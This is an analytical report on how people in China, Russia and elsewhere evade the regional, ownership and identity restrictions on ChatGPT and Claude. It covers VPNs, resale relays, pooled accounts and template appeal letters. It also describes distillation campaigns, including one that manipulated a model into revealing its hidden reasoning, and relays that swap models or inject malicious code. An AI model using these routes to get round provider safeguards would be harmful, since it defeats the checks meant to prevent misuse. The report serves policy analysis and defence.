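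Italians had few substitutes for ChatGPT. Google's chatbot reached the European Union only in July 2023, and Anthropic's in 2024. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, was already available, and GitHub Copilot kept working throughout. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers switched to Copilot by comparing projects in languages it fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. They call the two results similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but some switching would produce a smaller drop in the supported languages.

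### ChatGPT in Chinese science

Both OpenAI and the Chinese state had blocked ChatGPT in China since its launch. OpenAI did not accept users in China, and the state filtered the site and told large technology companies not to offer it. A researcher in Beijing needed a foreign internet connection and, at first, a foreign phone number to open an account. If these obstacles worked, Chinese scientists should have used ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere.

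Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested this on preprints, the papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the writing:

1. They collected thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and had ChatGPT polish each one.
2. They trained a program to tell the originals from the polished versions. ChatGPT overused some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and used others less than people do.
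3. They checked the program on abstracts it had not seen, and on papers whose authors had declared that they used AI. It did better than two commercial AI detectors.
4. They ran it on preprints in biology, medicine, computing, physics and other fields up to March 2024, and sorted these by the countries of their authors. A paper counted as coming from a blocked country only if none of its authors worked in a permitted one.

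By August 2023 the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was available. It had wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of papers from before ChatGPT's release, with no consistent bias against blocked countries, so false alarms cannot explain the gap. After adjusting for field and month, use in blocked countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher in the other fields.

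Chinese scientists write in a foreign language and so had more to gain from ChatGPT, which means even more of them might have used it without a block. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared blocked countries only with other Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the blocked countries. This comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because Chinese scientists may also face stronger pressure to publish in English than South Korean scientists do.

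Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison. The researchers can be nearly certain that any AI they detected was ChatGPT only in the first ten weeks, up to early February 2023. They found no significant difference between blocked and permitted countries then, and they take this as a sign that the block did not work. But hardly anyone was using ChatGPT for abstracts yet. The margin of error is as large as the likely rate of use, so the early figures are also compatible with a block that kept most Chinese scientists out.

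By the summer other models were available, although the main Western ones had similar country restrictions. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese rival, was open only to invited users until the end of August 2023. Language-editing companies abroad could also have used ChatGPT on behalf of Chinese authors who never accessed it themselves.

The figures are shares of papers, and a team of six needs only one member with a working account, so even if every flagged paper involved ChatGPT, 22% of papers does not mean that 22% of scientists got round the block. The method also misses scientists who used ChatGPT for code or reading but wrote their own abstracts. If scientists in permitted countries did this more often, the study understates use in those countries. Scientists are also unusually well placed to evade a block, since many have studied abroad and have colleagues there.

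Even with these doubts, the result makes it unlikely that the block excluded most Chinese researchers. It does not show what strict enforcement would do, because OpenAI was not strictly enforcing its list in 2023.

### The API cut-off of July 2024

In late June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries. The new measures would start on 9 July, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). The rule against such traffic already existed, and an OpenAI spokeswoman described the change to BNN Bloomberg (2024) as "additional steps" to block traffic from places the company did not support.

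Until then OpenAI had refused requests when it detected a VPN or similar tool, but had enforced its limits lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It appears to have kept answering API calls from countries it did not support. Ordinary Chinese users reached ChatGPT through VPNs or other companies' apps, while developers routed API requests through servers abroad, according to OODAloop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. Some of those apps served many people from a single developer's account, so closing one account could cut off thousands of users who had never dealt with OpenAI.

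OpenAI did not explain the timing. A month earlier, it had reported closing accounts used by covert propaganda campaigns, some of them linked to China.

The warnings also reached developers who were trying to follow the rules. The Decoder describes one who received the email, tried to block traffic from unsupported regions, and still could not tell which of several API keys had caused the problem. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support staff said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The requests seemed to have passed through a small program that the developer ran on Cloudflare's network, and made up about 5% of the traffic. Cloudflare usually runs such programs in a data centre near the visitor, so a business in a supported country can appear to call OpenAI from Hong Kong because one of its customers lives or is travelling there.

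That case shows how blocking an API differs from blocking a chatbot. A chatbot provider can locate the person using the service, but an API provider sees only the server that makes the request. To keep out users in China, OpenAI had to make its customers responsible for blocking them, and it gave this customer little help in finding them.

### Where the stranded developers went

Chinese companies began competing for OpenAI's customers as soon as the news broke. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a Tencent-backed start-up, posted notices urging developers to move to their models, and Baidu offered free usage to those who switched. The firms had already cut prices sharply that spring. Many accepted requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer could often switch by changing a few lines of code, although instructions tuned for one model might need rewriting for another.

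Chinese users had much better substitutes than Italians had in April 2023. The best Chinese models still lagged behind OpenAI's in mid-2024, and the loss mattered most to people doing difficult work, such as advanced programming. For customer-service bots, translation and summaries, a cheaper domestic model was often good enough. It was also good enough for much of the misuse that worries providers, such as writing spam and propaganda, so the cut-off probably stopped little of it.

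Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, Azure, and said that its service to China had not changed. Approved business customers there could still use models it hosted in other countries. A large Chinese company with an Azure contract therefore kept access, while a student or a two-person start-up with an OpenAI key lost it. Microsoft could argue that it knew who its customers were, whereas OpenAI often knew only an email address, a phone number and a payment card. But a business customer can also misuse a model, and has a larger budget for doing so.

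OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts it cut off, so it is unknown how many developers switched to Chinese models, moved to Azure or found another way to reach OpenAI. A business has more reason than an individual to switch, because it cannot promise its customers a service that may stop overnight. Someone who only wants help with an abstract can put up with an unreliable connection or buy access from a reseller, a trade that later grew. The cut-off therefore probably pushed companies towards Chinese suppliers more than it reduced private use of ChatGPT.

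## Anthropic's rules on ownership, identity and VPN use, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 OpenAI began enforcing its existing location rule more strictly, whereas Anthropic later changed its own rules. In July 2025 Anthropic still offered Claude to any customer "physically located" in a supported region. In September it added a rule about who controls the customer's company, and in April 2026 it began asking some users to prove their identity. Both steps could catch people whom an IP address lookup had let through, but they also affected people living in permitted countries.

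### The ownership rule of September 2025

Anthropic announced its rule against companies controlled from unsupported regions on 4 September 2025. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls this the first public move by a major American AI company to refuse customers because of foreign ownership. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, Chinese firms had kept access by setting up subsidiaries abroad, many of them in Singapore. Location checks don't stop these subsidiaries, because they really are based in supported countries.

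Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled firms partly because Chinese laws can compel companies to share data. It also warned that these firms could use Claude for distillation, or to build products that end up serving "adversarial military and intelligence services", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*.

Ownership is a good guide to whether a company can be legally compelled to hand over what it has built or learned with Claude, since a parent company in Shenzhen can order its Singapore subsidiary to do so. It is a much weaker guide to military use, because most employees of a large Chinese technology company do ordinary commercial work, and a military supplier can hire a contractor with no Chinese owners. It is also a weak guide to distillation, because a company can copy a model through accounts it doesn't own.

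The rule is also broader than what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed seven months earlier in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said AI companies could offer China API access for work such as drug development and energy while restricting military uses. Under the rule, even a Chinese-owned drug developer in Singapore loses access. Huxiu's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans, cites the interview and describes Anthropic's actual policy as much stricter.

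Anthropic's 50% threshold is slightly looser than OFAC's for sanctioned owners, because ownership of exactly half doesn't trigger it. A joint venture split equally between a German and a Chinese carmaker therefore passes Anthropic's numerical test. Anthropic could still refuse it, because the rule bars control in general and gives majority ownership as one example.

Indirect ownership is harder to measure. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36% of the software firm, which is below the 50% limit. But each company holds a majority of the next, so the Shenzhen company controls the whole chain. OFAC, the US sanctions office, checks ownership at each link in the chain. Anthropic didn't specify a method in its announcement.

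The rule applies to every unsupported region, although The Decoder describes it as aimed at countries that the US government treats as adversaries. Anthropic's list of supported places leaves out Ethiopia, Kosovo and others for which none of the stated reasons is convincing. Each doubtful omission therefore also restricts companies abroad. Read literally, the rule bars Ethiopian Airlines staff in Frankfurt from using Claude at work.

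### Getting round the ownership rule

The rule covers both direct customers and companies that use Claude through a cloud provider. An Anthropic executive acknowledged that some business would go to competitors and estimated the lost revenue at a few hundred million dollars.

By July 2026, some of the most obvious targets of Anthropic's restrictions had reportedly found ways round them. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal names Microsoft's Azure among the services. In response, Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts around the world. If the reports are right, large companies kept access more easily than start-ups,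 as they had after OpenAI's cut-off in 2024.

In September 2026, Anthropic's enforcement seems to have reached customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in China. *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, reports a wave of Claude bans among them. It also reports that Anthropic identified one account in Singapore because it was used on the previous Sunday, which was a working day in mainland China to make up for the Mid-Autumn holiday. This story may not be true, since Huxiu mentions a closure over a make-up workday among the jokes then circulating online. Working that Sunday would also be weak evidence of Chinese ownership, because a Singaporean firm with mainland clients might do so too.

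### What the identity check asks for

Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. Users who are asked to verify their identity must photograph an original government-issued photo ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses scans, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper documents. It accepts documents from "most countries" without naming the exceptions. A refugee whose only document is a temporary paper permit would fail, as would someone who has sent their only passport away for renewal. Users who fail because of a blurred photo can try again, and can contact Anthropic if they run out of attempts.

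An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check and holds the images. Anthropic is the legal "data controller", meaning that it decides what happens to the personal data, including how long Persona keeps the images. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example when reviewing an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on them, and shares them with others only when the law requires it. Persona may use the data to improve its own fraud prevention.

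Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the policy added the category "facial geometry templates", numerical descriptions of a face that software can compare with a photo. These may count as biometric data under some US state laws. Illinois, for instance, requires companies to get written consent before collecting such data.

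The policy is vague about who must provide identification, allowing Anthropic to ask for it "in certain circumstances". According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesman said the requirement applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal before losing access. Anthropic's help page describes a wider use, including checks when people try to use certain capabilities and as part of routine reviews. SC Media also reports that users had criticised Persona's data retention and its links to Peter Thiel, an investor in both Persona and Anthropic.

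Techzine, a European technology news site, notes that the policy covers individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) but not business plans or the API. It suggests that the checks make it harder to get round the rules by sharing accounts. It also suggests that Anthropic may have wanted the checks to restore two models it had withdrawn in June, after a US order barred foreign nationals from using them. The checks started two months before the order, so restoring the models can't have been their original purpose, and the account-sharing explanation fits the timing better.

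An identity document is poorly suited to enforcing the rules on location and ownership, because it doesn't show where its holder is today or who owns their employer. The check is more useful against someone who runs many accounts, because each account needs a different real person with a document. That raises costs for resellers and companies that copy models, although sellers soon offered accounts that had already passed the check. Legitimate users could be harmed if Anthropic treats nationality, the one new fact a passport supplies, as a sign of location.

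### The rules as restated in November 2026

Anthropic's updated Usage Policy, which governs what people may do with Claude, took effect on 12 November 2026. Its announcement included a section headed "Clarifying our Supported Regions Policy", which set off the Russian reports of a new ban, although the list of regions hadn't changed since May. According to Meduza, the policy excludes three groups:

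- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees, even when the employees are in a supported one;
- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

The rule on employees covers people who would pass every other test. It bars a French accountant in Paris who works remotely for a Moscow company, even though she is in a supported country and has a French passport and bank card. It is unclear from Meduza's summary whether she may use Claude for her own purposes, such as planning a holiday. If she opens a personal account, Anthropic has no easy way to find out who employs her.

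It's unclear whether the ownership rules apply to founders who have moved abroad from unsupported regions. The numerical test of September 2025 counts shares held by companies, so it doesn't cover a Chinese engineer who lives in Singapore and personally owns her whole start-up. Meduza's summary of the current policy includes stakes held by people "from" unsupported regions. Her company can use Claude if "from" refers to residence, but not if it refers to nationality. Either way, nothing in the policy bars her from using Claude as an individual.

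The substantive changes in November were to the rules on conduct. Anthropic made explicit that nobody may use Claude to build guidance and control software for weapons, and it combined in one section its rules against fake-account networks run by state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms. These rules apply in every country and directly address some of the misuse that a user's country predicts only roughly. They are harder to enforce than country restrictions because Anthropic has to look at what a person does with the model, and some uses are ambiguous.

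Anthropic may have enforced its regional rules more strictly without changing their text. Users reported new identity prompts on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). One user had passed a check on 31 October, then faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic may ask for identification after someone uses Claude from an unsupported area or resells access without permission. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed after them.

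### Who reported losing access

The evidence about individual bans comes almost entirely from users' own posts, and many of these people had reasons to leave out details.

**VPN users in Hong Kong and Russia.** At the beginning of October 2026, users reported that Anthropic was closing accounts for VPN use. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026) places the closures in Hong Kong, where people commonly use VPNs to reach Claude. A day later, Jin's *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (2026) reported similar complaints from Russia and noted that Anthropic had announced no policy change. Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* reports that some of the closed accounts had foreign IP addresses and foreign payment methods. If so, Anthropic must have used other signals or recognised that the addresses belonged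 to VPNs.

These users were breaking the written rules, because Hong Kong and Russia are unsupported whether or not a person uses a VPN. Those who used Claude only for ordinary purposes were still shut out as a side effect of blocking misuse.

**Founders in China.** In April 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that Claude had become popular with Chinese start-ups and large technology companies that got round the restrictions. A co-founder of an AI start-up in Beijing lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week the identity checks began, although he didn't know whether they were the cause. Over the weekend he switched to Codex, the equivalent from OpenAI, which also refused customers in China but didn't ask for identification. Anthropic's stricter enforcement moved his business to an American competitor with looser checks, and it would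 do the same with someone misusing Claude.

**Russian passport holders abroad.** The reports hardest to reconcile with the written policy came in late October. Meduza describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who paid for Claude and used it for work and personal projects. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription, then closed his account two days later, immediately after he uploaded his passport. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar closures. Claude is available in all three countries. Another Russian passport holder said his appeal failed, though he could still export his conversations.

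The Supported Regions Policy has no rule on nationality or citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic had not commented.

The best evidence that the passport mattered is that several people said they lost access as soon as they uploaded it, which suggests that software reacted to the document. But if Anthropic's spokesman was right that it asks people whose accounts it has already flagged, many of them would have lost access whatever document they showed. Russians who opened an account before emigrating are especially likely to be flagged, because they opened it from an unsupported location. People who pass the check also have little reason to write about it.

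One banned user in Georgia published a message that gave another explanation. According to the message, the ban was due to many "signals" of usage policy breaches, which staff had then reviewed. Nobody has authenticated the message, and it doesn't specify the breach. A staff review would also be hard to reconcile with a ban that came within moments of the upload, unless the review was already finished.

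Some users with Chinese passports reportedly passed the identity check and kept their accounts, while others passed and lost access later. If these reports are right, Anthropic doesn't automatically ban everyone with a passport from an unsupported country. It might treat Russian and Chinese documents differently, or use the passport as one signal among several, which would explain why people with the same kind of passport had different results. In that case, a passport would count most against people with little else to prove where they live. Meduza reports that the bans affected Russians who lived outside Russia without a residence permit in another country.

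| Who reported a closure | Where they were | Possible ground in the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| VPN users (CNews, Jin) | Hong Kong, Russia | Location |
| Start-up co-founder (The Information) | Beijing | Location |
| Cloud customer (雷峰网) | Singapore | Ownership, if the firm was Chinese-controlled |
| Russian passport holders (Meduza) | New Zealand, Georgia, Armenia | None from the passport alone; an account opened in Russia or a Russian employer would be a ground |
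| Chinese passport holders (EconoTimes) | Not given | Location if they were in China; otherwise none from the passport alone |

### How many bans were mistakes

Anthropic's overall figures don't separate regional bans from others. According to Huxiu's summary of the company's transparency report, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users submitted 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 10.6% of those appealed.

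Applying the same 10.6% to every closed account would give 1.2 million mistakes. This is almost certainly too high, because people who create thousands of fake accounts rarely appeal. Reversals are also an imperfect count of mistakes. Some people banned in error gave up or never appealed. Some who were rightly banned won their appeals, because Chinese forums have circulated ready-made appeal letters with invented explanations since 2024. These letters also harm honest users, because a real traveller's explanation of an odd login now looks like one of the templates.

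Huxiu's examples suggest that enforcement was erratic. One long-standing Pro subscriber lost his account, opened another with the same connection and card, and lost that within a minute. Anthropic then restored the first account and apologized. Another user in mainland China, who had used Claude for more than a year, was told that he appeared to be under 18. A user who had not tried to hide his Chinese time zone and language reported that all three of his accounts still worked.

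By October 2026 Claude had a Chinese interface and accepted UnionPay, China's main card network, and customers could select China as a billing region. These changes are compatible with the policy, because many Chinese speakers live in supported places such as Taiwan and Singapore, and some emigrants still pay with a card from home. But they make it harder for Anthropic to treat language or a Chinese card as evidence that someone is in China.

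### What 5% to 7% of revenue measures

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, on 26 October and amended it a week later. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the company disclosed that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for that period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid about $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

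This category is much wider than Claude's business in blocked countries. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to comply with the Usage Policy, the Supported Regions Policy and the terms of particular services, so breaking any of these breaks the commercial terms. The *Usage Policy* covers many kinds of harm and applies to users everywhere, including those who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. The total could therefore include business from a fraudster in Ohio or a marketing firm in London that runs fake accounts. Huxiu assumes that Chinese users account for a considerable part of the total, which is plausible given how common evasion is in China.

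Neither Huxiu nor EconoTimes reports a breakdown by type of breach. Customers who broke the regional rules paid about $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion if they accounted for a quarter of the money, and $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion if they accounted for three quarters.

The figure could also overstate regional evasion, because it describes revenue from customers and so probably includes everything a customer paid, even if only one team broke the rules. It could understate evasion because it leaves out customers Anthropic never caught, and those who hide their location best are the least likely to be caught.

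The $1.66 billion figure also doesn't show how many people were involved. It would take more than nine million ordinary subscribers paying $20 a month for nine months to reach that total, but a few hundred large companies could spend the same amount. The figure leaves out free users, who may make up most of the people shut out.

In September 2025 the executive expected a loss of a few hundred million dollars. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion, or about $5.5 billion a year. If the expected loss was an annual figure of, say, $200 million to $300 million, it was about 4% to 5% of revenue. That is close to the later 5% to 7%, even though the ownership rule had been in force for a year by then. The two figures measure different things, but there is no sign in them that the rule had removed most of the prohibited business.

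Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement might affect its growth, but that it couldn't predict when or by how much. EconoTimes stresses that this isn't a forecast of lost sales. Some affected customers could stay by ending the prohibited use, but a Chinese-owned subsidiary could stay only if its owners sold their majority stake.

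## The resale market for blocked models in China

Anthropic and OpenAI refuse users in China, and the Chinese government blocks their websites. Relay services, which Chinese developers call 中转站 ("transfer stations"), get customers past both barriers by forwarding their requests through accounts in permitted countries. They take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and by 2026 many sold access to American models for a fraction of the official price.

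### Beijing's filter comes first

People in China need a VPN to open Claude's website, before any of Anthropic's own checks apply. Estimates of the share of internet users there who use a VPN have ranged from 3% to 30%. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) narrowed the range using leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells surveillance and censorship technology. Geedge had monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang, the heavily policed region where most Uyghurs live. Its weekly reports cover two of the three main carriers from January to July 2023.

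Google drew more visitors than any other foreign service in the reports, from about 48,000 IP addresses a day. Batke and Edelson doubled this to allow for missing data, which gave them a minimum of 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the region's population. For a maximum, they used all traffic to and from foreign countries, which averaged just over 4% of the traffic crossing the region's borders. They conclude that VPN users are a low single-digit percentage of the population. People in Xinjiang have unusual reasons to be afraid, but Batke and Edelson argue that even if use elsewhere were two or three times higher, it would probably stay in single digits.

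Both limits are uncertain. Many of the Google connections carried too little data to load a page, so some of those 48,000 addresses probably had no working VPN. The 4% measures traffic rather than people, so it would miss many users if most turned on a VPN only occasionally. The figures also predate the coding tools that now attract Chinese programmers to American models. Still, they make the highest earlier estimates look unlikely.

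China has more than a billion internet users, so if 3% use a VPN, that would be over 30 million people. For nearly everyone else, Claude's website would still not load if Anthropic dropped its block. Blocking by American companies therefore mainly affects people who can already get through China's filter, such as programmers, academics and staff of firms with a state-approved VPN. This helps explain how ChatGPT could leave traces in 22% of Chinese preprints when so few people use a VPN.

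Relay services let more people in China use blocked models, because their customers need neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card. Under Chinese rules, an AI service must register and pass a security assessment, which most relays have not done. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, writes that the authorities have little interest in stopping developers from using American models and that small relays mostly go unpunished, though the risk of punishment rises as a relay grows.

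### Who sells and who buys

Almost no one in this trade handles every step. Some merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other suppliers sell foreign phone numbers and payment cards. Relays buy from them, spread customers' requests across many accounts and replace the accounts that the provider closes. Some of a relay's customers are resellers, who sell small amounts of access on shopping sites such as Taobao. If Anthropic shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can appear within hours.

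Most buyers want the models for ordinary work. They include professors, students, hobbyists and company programmers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reports that engineers at several Chinese technology companies prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months.

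Account bans also send customers to the relays. In *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans published on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, a user who won back a closed account in 2024 says he now dares to use only relays.

Some relays advertise openly. Justin Sun, founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, launched one called b.ai on 1 May 2026, offering Claude, GPT, Gemini and Chinese models through a single key. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), it had more than two million users by early July and processed up to 18.69 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That is about 9,300 tokens per registered user at its peak, which a coding assistant can use in minutes. Most users were probably inactive, and many may have joined for the free credit.

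Nobody has measured the whole market. Qian points out that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and suggests that this is partly because Chinese users connect through Singapore. But Singapore is also rich and well connected and has many regional offices, so its ranking can't be used to count Chinese customers.

### How a reseller undercuts the maker

Reselling can be legitimate. OpenRouter, an American company, gives developers access to more than 300 models through one connection, under agreements with the models' makers. It charges the makers' prices plus a fee on deposits. Transfer stations can be much cheaper because they often pay far less than the official price for access.

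| Seller | Price compared with the official one | Source of the access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | The same, plus a 5.5% fee | Agreements with model makers |
| EasyRouter, run by the Chinese company Cheetah Mobile | 15% lower | Official channels, according to its chief executive |
| Typical transfer station (Qian) | 70% to 90% lower | A mixture of accounts |
| Account pool (Huxiu) | 70% to 95% lower | Stolen, leaked and discounted accounts |

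Several of the savings come from the provider's own pricing. A reseller can collect the free credit that new accounts receive, buy other customers' unused allowances, or exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. It can also divide a flat-rate subscription among several people. Suppose a $200 monthly plan allows use that would cost $2,000 through the API. Resellers commonly charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, per dollar of the official price, so customers who together use the whole allowance pay $280, and the reseller keeps $80. The provider probably priced the plan assuming that most subscribers would leave much of it unused.

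Other accounts cost the reseller almost nothing because someone paid for them with a stolen card. Huxiu says the cheapest pools consist mainly of hijacked or leaked accounts and discounted subscriptions. Qian thinks the share that depends on card fraud is hard to establish.

Relay operators can see every prompt and answer in full, and a programmer's session may include private code, engineering decisions and a tested solution. Logs of these sessions would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian couldn't verify how widely operators sell the logs or who buys them. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but they could have come from sources other than relays.

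### What the buyer receives

Customers can't see which model answered, so a relay can send a request for Anthropic's best model to a cheaper one and label the reply with the expensive model's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a paper from Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, compared the output of 17 unofficial services with that of the official APIs. Qian reports that a service claiming to offer Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored 83.82%. Across the paper's tests, the performance gap reached 47.21%. The researchers also ran "fingerprint" tests, which check whether answers match the advertised model's known response patterns, and 45.83% of these failed.

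Huxiu blames the poor results on overloaded services that limit each request and on extra filtering and rewriting of answers. Overloading could lower a score, but it wouldn't make one model answer like another, so the failed fingerprints suggest that at least some sellers substituted models. Besides wasting money, someone checking a medical question on what they think is Gemini could get a much worse answer. The paper also found that the services' safety behaviour was unpredictable, so a buyer can't assume that the refusals built into the official product still work.

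*Your Agent Is Mine*, another 2026 paper, looked for outright attacks. Its researchers bought access to 28 paid relays from shops on Shopify and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, collected 400 free ones from public forums, and planted decoy credentials. Nine relays (about 2%) inserted malicious code into answers, 17 (about 4%) tried to use the decoy keys to an Amazon cloud account, and one stole cryptocurrency. Even low rates matter to a programmer who lets an AI agent run commands on a work computer, because one malicious relay is enough to do harm. Free relays made up most of the sample, so the percentages may not hold for the paid services that most regular customers use.

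The trade also harms people who never use it. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for someone else. Others can later use copies of the recruits' faces and documents to open bank accounts or apply for loans, and the recruits, who were paid a few dollars, may be held responsible.

### Many users behind one account

Providers rely on linking requests to the people who make them. If one account sends a series of suspicious requests, the provider can read them together and close the account. Behind a relay, hundreds of people may share one account, and one person's requests may be spread across many accounts. The provider sees the relay's address and a mixture of unrelated prompts.

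Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across accounts, once found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Qian argues that Clio would have more trouble detecting someone who split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them across a pool of accounts. The pooled accounts that let a student in Shanghai use Claude would work equally well for a terrorist in any country.

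If a provider closes a resale account because of one dangerous user, everyone who shares it loses access, while that user continues through another account in the reseller's pool. Besides excluding people, the country block gives millions of ordinary people a reason to use services that hide the few users the provider most needs to find. Cheap resale would exist without the block, since low prices attract customers anywhere, but dangerous users would have fewer honest customers in China to hide among.

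### Copying models through proxy accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the traffic concerned programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce "censorship-safe" replies to questions about topics such as dissidents.

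Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

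The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The campaigns stood out only when Anthropic looked at many accounts together and saw thousands of variations on the same few prompts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

Other American companies and the White House made similar complaints. In a 12 February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. On 23 April the White House issued a memo about "industrial-scale" copying by Chinese entities through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

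Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treat the proxies as a tool that a few laboratories designed for copying, when the proxies belong to a much larger trade that sells to everyone. Anthropic's own account, in which the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers, partly supports this. Action against the three companies would leave the relays in business. Targeting the relays themselves would affect many thousands of people who are not copying anything.

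All three companies were already in a blocked country when they did this, so the block alone did not stop them. It may not have made copying expensive either, because a laboratory that bought through the cheapest relays could have paid less than a lawful American customer. The block does prevent Anthropic from selling the training material openly, and it gives the company a second ground for closing accounts, although Anthropic's terms forbid this kind of copying in any country.

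OpenAI found a further campaign that began in the first week of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the model into repeating its protected reasoning, the working notes it writes before an answer and normally hides from users, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

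### Detecting the copying instead of the country

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data copiers obtain by 90% to 99%. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it warned that copying lets companies build models close to the best ones, which they have released without comparable safeguards. It said, for example, that Zhipu had copied the hacking abilities of leading American models.

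The safeguards concentrate on Claude's reasoning, because it teaches a copy more than the final answers do. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, describes a test in which Anthropic trained copies on two kinds of material. The copy that learned from complete reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, and the one that learned from summaries solved 71.8%. There are three main measures:

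- Limits on who can read or alter the stored reasoning. Since 31 August, for example, new API accounts can't edit the record of a conversation with the newest models.
- A two-stage classifier, a program that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Penalties for repeated attempts, including lower usage limits, charges for blocked requests and account closure.

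Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to copying, some within two hours of the first attempt. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. For comparison, b.ai would need almost two months at its peak rate to process one trillion tokens.

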